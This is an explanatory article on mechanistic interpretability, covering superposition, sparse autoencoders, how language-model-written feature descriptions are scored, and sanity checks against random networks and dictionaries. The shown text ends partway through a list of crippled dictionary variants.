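# Validating feature-based explanations of neural networks, and how features form during training

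## What a feature-based explanation claims

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them using examples until the outputs are close to what the developers want. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its developers choose the layout of the calculation and the training text, but training sets the individual weights, and inspecting billions of them reveals very little about what the network has learned.

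Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internals. Much of this work explains a network in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network itself represents and may use, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge". A feature-based explanation names such properties and says what each one does. These explanations tend to be short and readable, but they can be ambiguous. A researcher who reports that some unit inside a model "represents Paris" could be making at least four different claims, which need different evidence, even though most readers would feel they knew what the researcher meant.

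### Activations, neurons and directions

When a network processes an input, each step of the calculation produces a list of numbers called activations. The weights stay the same for every input but the activations change, so activations are the natural place to look for what the network represents about a particular input. A list of *n* numbers can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers talk about activation vectors and directions.

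Most language models are transformers. At each token a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes two updates and adds them to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

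$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. Because each component adds its output to the sum, one can ask what any single component contributed.

An MLP multiplies its input by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second table to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. In the original transformer, the function was the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

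Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one feature, but many neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in an image classifier that respond cleanly to curves, but finds such neurons rare in large language models.

A neuron can respond to two features without the network losing any information. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but measuring activity along those two directions still separates them. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes, because no operation there treats one coordinate differently from another.

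So researchers usually look for features as directions. On this picture an activation vector is a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed direction belonging to feature $i$ and $f_i$ says how strongly the feature is present on the current input. Adding more of $w_i$ makes the vector "more French", say, and measuring how far $h$ extends along $w_i$ gives a reading of how French the text is. The field calls this the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite a fair number of counterexamples, among them features that need several dimensions at once.

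### More features than dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions can contain at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to represent far more properties than its residual stream has dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular.

Suppose three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and each stands for one feature. Their coordinates are $w_A = (1, 0)$, $w_B = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_C = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The stored vector is the sum of the active features' arrows. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results), then applying a ReLU. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, and this overlap causes any errors in reading features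 back.

| Active features | Stored vector | Read-outs for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one of the three features is active, the other two read −0.5 instead of zero. The ReLU sets those negative readings to zero, so two dimensions are enough to recover all three values exactly. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading, and both read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

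The two-feature failure is milder. If at most two features are ever active, and never with negative values, every point in the plane comes from exactly one combination, so a better decoder could recover the right values. Recovery therefore depends on the decoder as well as the directions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

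This overlap causes few errors when features are rare, because two are then seldom active together. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs and two or more on about 0.03%. The network makes a small error on those few inputs, but it can represent a third feature. The tradeoff improves in larger spaces. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each overlap can be slight.

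All this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but so would the 45-degree rotation, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons become polysemantic even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If a network stores many features in overlapping directions, and only a few are active at a time, researchers can try to recover them by training a second, much simpler network on its activations. This second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs each activation vector from a few active units out of a great many. The units are called latents, and the full set of latents with their directions is called a dictionary.

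For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those amounts, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

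The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, and it pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction. Later designs often drop the penalty and keep only the largest few latents on each input.

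In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the form above to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They fitted dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in photographs, although the team fitted the dictionary only on text. Roughly 65% of the latents in that dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

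Transcoders and crosscoders are related to the SAE. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP, from its input, so the latents describe a step of the computation. A crosscoder shares one set of latents across several layers, models or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training).

Many papers, including the one by Templeton and colleagues, call the units of an SAE "features". It is safer to distinguish latents, which a researcher has fitted, from features, which the network has, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) does. The training objective above rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. It does not take into account meaning or what later layers do with $x$, so those parts may not be the network's own. A dictionary with 34 million latents is therefore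 not evidence that the network has 34 million features.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose, then, that someone says "this latent represents Paris". They may mean any of these:

1. The description fits. When the latent is active, the text has to do with Paris.
2. The latent is a unit of the network. The network itself handles Paris as one thing, along this direction, and the latent is not a by-product of how someone fitted the dictionary.
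3. The network uses it. Change the latent's value, and the output changes in ways that have to do with Paris.
4. It has a stated place in a larger computation. Certain earlier latents switch it on, it acts on certain later ones, and that is how the model gets from "the Eiffel Tower" to "France".

Checking a description is the easiest of the four. Researchers collect text on which the latent is active and text on which it is inactive, then test whether the description distinguishes the two. Language models now do most of the scoring. Both kinds of text are necessary because a latent can be active only on mentions of Paris and still miss half of them, if a more specific latent activates on those instead. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that is inactive on the word "short", which has its own latent.

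A good fit is weak evidence that the network has any such unit, because one can write a good description for a direction chosen in almost any way. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

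The sparsity penalty can also produce latents that are not units of the network. Suppose a network stores "Paris" and "restaurant review" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the two often occur together. Two separate latents, each active at 1, add 2 to the right-hand term. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions can represent the same combination and adds only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. If the combination is common enough, the dictionary with the lower total penalty has a latent for reviews of Paris restaurants. That latent would be easy to describe, but it would be an artefact of the penalty. Evidence that a latent is a unit of the network therefore has to come from outside a single fit. Either the same latent appears again with another random start, dictionary size or method, or the method finds the right features in a test network whose features the researcher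 already knows.

A real direction in the activations may still have no effect on the network's output. An early layer can write information to the residual stream that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues describe nearly such a case. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction along which the activations varied greatly. Yet when they replaced the network's value along that direction with a value from another input, at every token after the first, the output barely changed. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output and its later activations used two latents for the same cluster.

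To show that the model uses a latent, a researcher has to intervene on it. The researcher ablates the latent (sets its contribution to zero or to its average) or amplifies it, and measures how the output changes. Barez and colleagues ask for evidence that removing the latent removes the behaviour, that activating it alone produces the behaviour, and that the effects stay within the concept the description names.

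A successful intervention does not settle the earlier questions. Elhage and colleagues remark that *cat* and *car* look like two features, whereas *cat + car* looks like a mixture of features. Pushing a model's activations hard along *cat + car* should still shift its text towards cats and cars, so the intervention would work even though the direction is a mixture.

An effect on the output also doesn't show how that effect came about. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A claim about a latent's place in a computation needs evidence that each named earlier latent drives it, that each named later one responds to it, and that blocking a particular connection has the predicted effect. Such claims describe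 circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. The account should also predict the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it. One of the more convincing demonstrations that Sharkey and colleagues list comes from an image classifier, where researchers who thought they understood its curve detectors replaced them with handmade parts.

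Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature. One of their extra levels concerns whether the network still behaves the same when a whole dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. They say that the levels are kinds of evidence, and that one does not necessarily imply the next. The four claims about Paris also grow more ambitious down the list, but each needs its own evidence.

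### No list of the right answers

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model, so researchers can't compare an explanation against them as they can in a toy network with three feature directions in a plane. Instead, they estimate the features from activations, using methods that already assume that features are directions and are rarely active.

Researchers do not agree on what would count as a correct feature-based explanation, because they define "feature" differently. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would count *cat + car* as a feature. The second, any property humans can understand, would exclude whatever a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. They tentatively settle on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledge that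 it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition, so a direction that does not influence behaviour is not a feature. Under that definition, calling something a feature also claims that the network uses it. Two researchers with different definitions can therefore agree on every measurement of a latent and still disagree about whether it is a feature.

Classical results show that if activations were sparse sums of fixed directions with little overlap, fitting a dictionary would recover those directions, up to their order and scale. But Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, where several different dictionaries may account for the same activations equally well.

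Failures are also hard to interpret. If a dictionary contains no latent for a concept, the fit may have been poor, the data may have been unsuitable, or the network may not represent the concept as a separate unit. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where SAEs fitted on general text had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs fitted on chat transcripts did. A method that recovered the basic units of a network should not depend so much on the data used to fit it. What the dictionary fails to reconstruct also matters. They recount that when researchers put the reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

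Their review, which pools the views of researchers from several companies and universities, describes interpretability as a cycle of three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. If validation fails, they revise the descriptions or the parts. The reviewers judge that the field has too often stopped after the second step, and that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions" has been commonplace. A faithful explanation, one that matches the computation the network carries out, looks much like a merely plausible one. To tell them apart, the reviewers propose testing whether the explanation yields good predictions about the network, such as when a latent is active, what an intervention will do, or which unusual inputs will make the model fail. The most demanding test is whether the explanation helps someone do a practical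 job better than they could with simpler methods, on tasks that were not chosen to favour it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether their own latents capture what the model computes.

Two further sources of evidence, a network's training history and a theory of why training produces features, do not depend on dissecting the finished network. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that studying how structure emerges during training may lead to better ways of dividing a network into parts. Training history also provides simple checks. The network cannot have learned a latent that is just as easy to find before training as after it, and a latent said to drive some ability should not appear long after the ability does. A theory would go further by predicting which features to expect.

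Ordinary networks permit superposition, but a designer can also choose an architecture that makes it harder, for instance by letting only a few neurons be active at once or by fixing most of the weights at zero. If that works, the units of the explanation are built into the network and nobody needs to fit a dictionary to find them, though someone still has to show that their descriptions fit and that they function as claimed. In a survey of attempts up to 2025, Sharkey and colleagues found that many of the resulting networks performed worse than ordinary ones and that superposition had returned anyway.

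## Testing the written description of a feature

A description such as "mentions of Paris" is a prediction of when the latent is active. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models to write and score the descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to SAE latents.

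### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version and ran it on dictionaries for two openly available models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text, and record where each latent is active and how strongly.
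2. For each latent, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which it is active. Mark the active tokens, list their strengths, and ask a language model (the explainer) for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, along with other excerpts but no activation values. The scorer predicts where the latent is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the record.

One latent was active on words like "retreat" and "back", and the explainer described these words as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

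The last two steps come in several variants, and a description can do well on one and badly on another. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation strength for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if the predictions are useless. A description scores higher for picking out the right tokens and for separating strong activations from weak ones. According to OpenAI's summary, most of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 scored poorly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. In one of the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues fitted, the descriptions of the first five latents scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was of the letter W and words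 beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was of "actions performed by a subject or object".

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should mainly separate active text from inactive text, because a latent is inactive almost everywhere. They use two tests that have yes-or-no answers and take less compute. In detection, the scorer reads an excerpt and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are marked correctly. The latent is active in half the excerpts, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Descriptions assigned at random had a median accuracy of 0.51 on both tests, while the explainer's descriptions of Gemma latents had medians of about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

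A description scores well on detection if it identifies the kind of passage that activates the latent, and on fuzzing if it identifies the kind of token. The explainer described one latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. That description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked verbs were easy to recognise, but 0.43 on detection because nearly any passage contains such a verb. The description of another latent, which responded to parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to tell links from other text, but 0.19 on simulation, where it had to identify the active parts of the link. The team also had people rate 81 descriptions, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The team recommends using more than one score.

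A low score may mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern, that the scorer misapplied a good description, or that the latent has no simple pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that the usual procedure makes these causes hard to tell apart.

### How the choice of examples flatters a description

High scores can mislead too. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages out of a million. Its strongest activations are all on Paris, and it responds more weakly to Lyon, Marseille and other French cities. The explainer sees only the strongest examples and writes "mentions of Paris". The table below gives the full counts. The inactive passages in its top row are about Paris Hilton or Paris, Texas.

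| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions Paris | 300 | 300 |
| Does not mention Paris | 700 | 998,700 |

Recall is the share of active passages that fit the description, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Precision is the share of fitting passages on which the latent is active, here 300 out of 600, or 50%. This is a poor description. But look at what happens when a scorer applies it, without making any mistakes, to 100 active and 100 inactive passages:

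| Active passages | Inactive passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | Random | about 100% |
| 100 from the full range | Random | about 65% |
| The 100 strongest | All mention Paris | 50% |
| 100 from the full range | All mention Paris | 15% |

Testing on the strongest activations doesn't reveal the description's poor recall, and testing on random inactive passages is unlikely to reveal its poor precision. A random sample of 100 inactive passages has only about a 3% chance of including any of the 300 that mention the wrong Paris.

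Paulo and colleagues found real latents like this one. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples for one latent, it described a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the full range, it added cushions and zones, along with "buff" and the television character Buffy. The team tested both descriptions on excerpts from every tenth of the activation range. The narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. The difference would not have shown if they had tested only the strongest excerpts.

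Sampling the full range gave better scores on average, but it can also lead the explainer to a worse description. For a latent that responded to food, often leftovers, the strongest examples produced a description that scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the full range produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Researchers can legitimately describe only a latent's strong activations if they state the cut-off and don't present the description as covering weaker ones.

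Easy inactive examples are a more persistent problem because latents are rarely active. If a latent is active on one passage in a thousand, a description that fits all of those passages and 1% of the others has an accuracy of 99.5% on a balanced test. In a million passages, however, it fits 1,000 active ones and 9,990 inactive ones, so its precision is about 9%. Paulo and colleagues add that when a latent responds to a particular word, random inactive excerpts seldom contain that word, so they can't show whether the latent responds to it everywhere or only in certain contexts.

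Broad descriptions benefit most from this. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter standard to some of the same descriptions, requiring the neuron to be active on all the texts about the concept and only on those. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. Another way to catch excessive breadth is to have a language model write new text from the description and check whether the latent is active on it. "Anything to do with France" would fail that test for the latent in the example, since most of the new text would be about wine or politics, whereas "mentions of Paris" would do rather well. This test favours narrow descriptions, while a test that starts from known active text favours broad ones, so the two should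 be used together.

### One neuron, three meanings

Sampling the full range of activations doesn't prevent a misleading description if all the text comes from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. In the top sentences from novels, people took out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each set looked like good evidence for a different description of the same neuron.

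To find out how common this was, the team had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 directions chosen at random. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across the four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

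Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mostly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction form a different cluster in each dataset. The annotators also contributed, as some found patterns nearly twice as often as others.

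Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across datasets, but one can't identify them from a single dataset. The team checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

SAE latents should be somewhat less prone to the illusion. Any set of novels contains ten sentences that activate a neuron most, whereas a latent may be inactive on all of them, which a researcher would notice. But the choice of text still matters. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of their main text collection, compared with 1% in a collection closer to the SAE's training data. Detection scores were nearly the same on both collections, at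 0.74 and 0.76, but similar averages don't show that a description written from one collection is accurate on the other. The description has to be tested on the second collection as well.

### Looking for counterexamples

To make inactive examples harder, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. In the example above, these would be sentences about Paris, Texas. They also have the explainer write each description in separate components, so that a latent that responds to several unrelated things does not need one vague phrase to cover them all. The explainer also refines its descriptions through a branching series of revisions. They report that both changes to the explainer improved the descriptions, and that the closer sentences exposed biases in existing methods.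 However, close inactive sentences mainly test precision, so they would not reveal that "mentions of Paris" leaves out Lyon.

OpenAI had earlier raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and revising the description. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent to propose several descriptions of a latent, design experiments to test them and revise them according to the results. In all such methods, the final score has to come from text not used in the revisions. Otherwise, it will partly measure how well the description was fitted to the text used to test it.

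Searching for counterexamples matters most when the description is ambitious. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that other methods would label as "reasoning" because they are more active on reasoning text than on other text. They tested whether inserting certain tokens into text was enough to activate the latents. They also had a language model look for counterexamples, including variants of the most strongly activating reasoning texts that did not activate the latent. In the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they conclude that sparse autoencoders can favour simple correlates of reasoning. Ordinary examples would not have exposed this, because the correlates and the reasoning usually occur together.

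*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates descriptions without using examples. The method inserts a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can also describe latents that were not in its training data. But the encoder determines when a latent is active, so a description derived from the decoder needs checking against text at least as much as any other.

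### Descriptions in a stricter language

Part of the trouble is English. "Reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format" could mean that the latent needs the characters "p.m.", or that any evening hour will do. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, have the explainer write patterns in a small formal language instead. It has three basic elements:

| Element | What it matches | Example |
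|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Any member of a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red", "blue" |

The explainer can put elements in sequence, allow alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, a pattern for colour words in politics would match "Green Party" but not "green apple". The description of the time latent becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

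The team compared these patterns with two established methods for writing English descriptions, using 100 latents per layer from three dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They judge the patterns to be as accurate as the English descriptions, but the statistics only partly support this. They could rule out a loss of more than 5% for all three dictionaries on a measure that resembles precision, but for only one on detection. The gains in brevity and consistency are clearer. The median pattern was 41 characters long, against 55 and 139 for the English methods. When the explainer was given different samples of the same latent's examples, it wrote identical patterns 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. This consistency helps in finding duplicate latents.

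Boggust and colleagues also gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 latents, and asked them to write phrases that would activate each latent and one near miss that would not. The patterns worked as well as English or better for 9 of the 12. All 12 latents already had accurate descriptions in both forms, so the study tests how well people understand a good description, and shows little about how often the explainer produces one. Some patterns were too short to be clear. The pattern `[:field musician:]` belongs to a latent that responds to the names of famous musicians, but a reader could reasonably expect it to respond to "guitarist". Latents that respond to many unrelated things got long and incoherent patterns. The explainer also worked from each latent's ten strongest examples, so the formal language does not prevent the mistake in the Paris example.

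### When the latent is active, and what it does

Even if a description had perfect precision and recall on every dataset anyone tried, that would not show that the latent is a unit of the network, since random baselines also score well in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It also would not show what the latent does. The neuron descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested had little or no value for predicting the effects of interventions.

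A latent can also have a clear effect and a poor score. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. OpenAI gives the converse example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and "active on full stops" would describe it perfectly either way.

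## Checking the tests against random networks and random dictionaries

A high score on a test means little until we know how something meaningless would score. Suppose 90% of genuine features would pass a test. If 30% of meaningless latents would also pass, a pass triples the odds that a latent is genuine. If 87% of them would pass, it raises those odds by only about 3%.

A null baseline is a network or dictionary that has learned nothing in the respect being tested. Researchers put it through the same procedure as the real one to see what score it gets. They can randomise the network's weights and then fit a dictionary as usual, which shows how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture alone. They can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary, which shows how high a dictionary can score without finding the network's own directions.

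### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and fitted SAEs to the residual stream of five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Initial vector for each token |
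|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting vectors |
| Re-randomised | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Noise of the same kind |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Control | Trained | Fresh noise every time the token occurs |

The control should fail because a token such as "Paris" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so the network has no stable input to use.

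The team scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The team also fitted a deliberately poor SAE to a trained model, with a small dictionary and only four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its latents got about the same description scores.

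The example latents suggest how this can happen in a random network. In the step-0 version of the largest model, which had not been trained on any text, one latent in layer 12 was most active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The network gives every occurrence of "trainers" the same initial vector. Its random layers scramble that vector but preserve enough information for an SAE to still detect the word.

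If an input is a sparse sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any single layer's weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse $z$ but new directions. Heap and colleagues also ran toy data through small random MLPs and found that the outputs could look sparser than the inputs. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add some of their own.

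The "trainers" latent is therefore a valid finding about the random network, whose activations do encode the token's identity. However, its high score is not evidence that training produced the latent.

To look for what training adds, the team measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the examples on which a latent is most active, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy of that distribution is

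$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

Entropy can't serve as a test by itself, since the control's latents had high entropy throughout and were meaningless. It is more useful when combined with description scores. In the random networks, latents with high entropy tended to have poor scores, and only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Even so, the measure would miss some learned features. A latent that is active only on the word "bank" in its financial sense has an entropy of 0, although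 the network must use context to distinguish that sense from others. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and say their results do not show that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned.

The team cites other comparisons that came out differently. In earlier work, description scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and in a study of chess models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The team suggests that text is a special case, because many concepts in text are rare and already correspond to particular words. A knight fork in chess, by contrast, has no token of its own. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relayed replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought that the scoring procedure explained part of them.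 That seems plausible, because a broad description can easily score well when the inactive excerpts are chosen at random.

### Known features that dictionaries miss

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues worked on the dictionary instead, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random feature directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as

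$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a strength close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the researchers had given them the correct settings for both.

For each true feature, the team measured recovery by finding the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.1, so a value above 0.8 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

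The team tried four types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka fits nested dictionaries of increasing size. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200), although their reconstructions still captured about 67% of the variation. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered. The other SAEs had learned a different set of directions that reconstructed the data tolerably well.

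Features in real text vary enormously in frequency, so the team also let the chance of activation range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data quite well while missing most of the features.

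The features in this data are uncorrelated, unlike those in real activations. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other types, though all of them explained at least 77% of the variance.

### Dictionaries with random parts

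For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three crippled versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, and training may move each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.
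- The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors $e_i$, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

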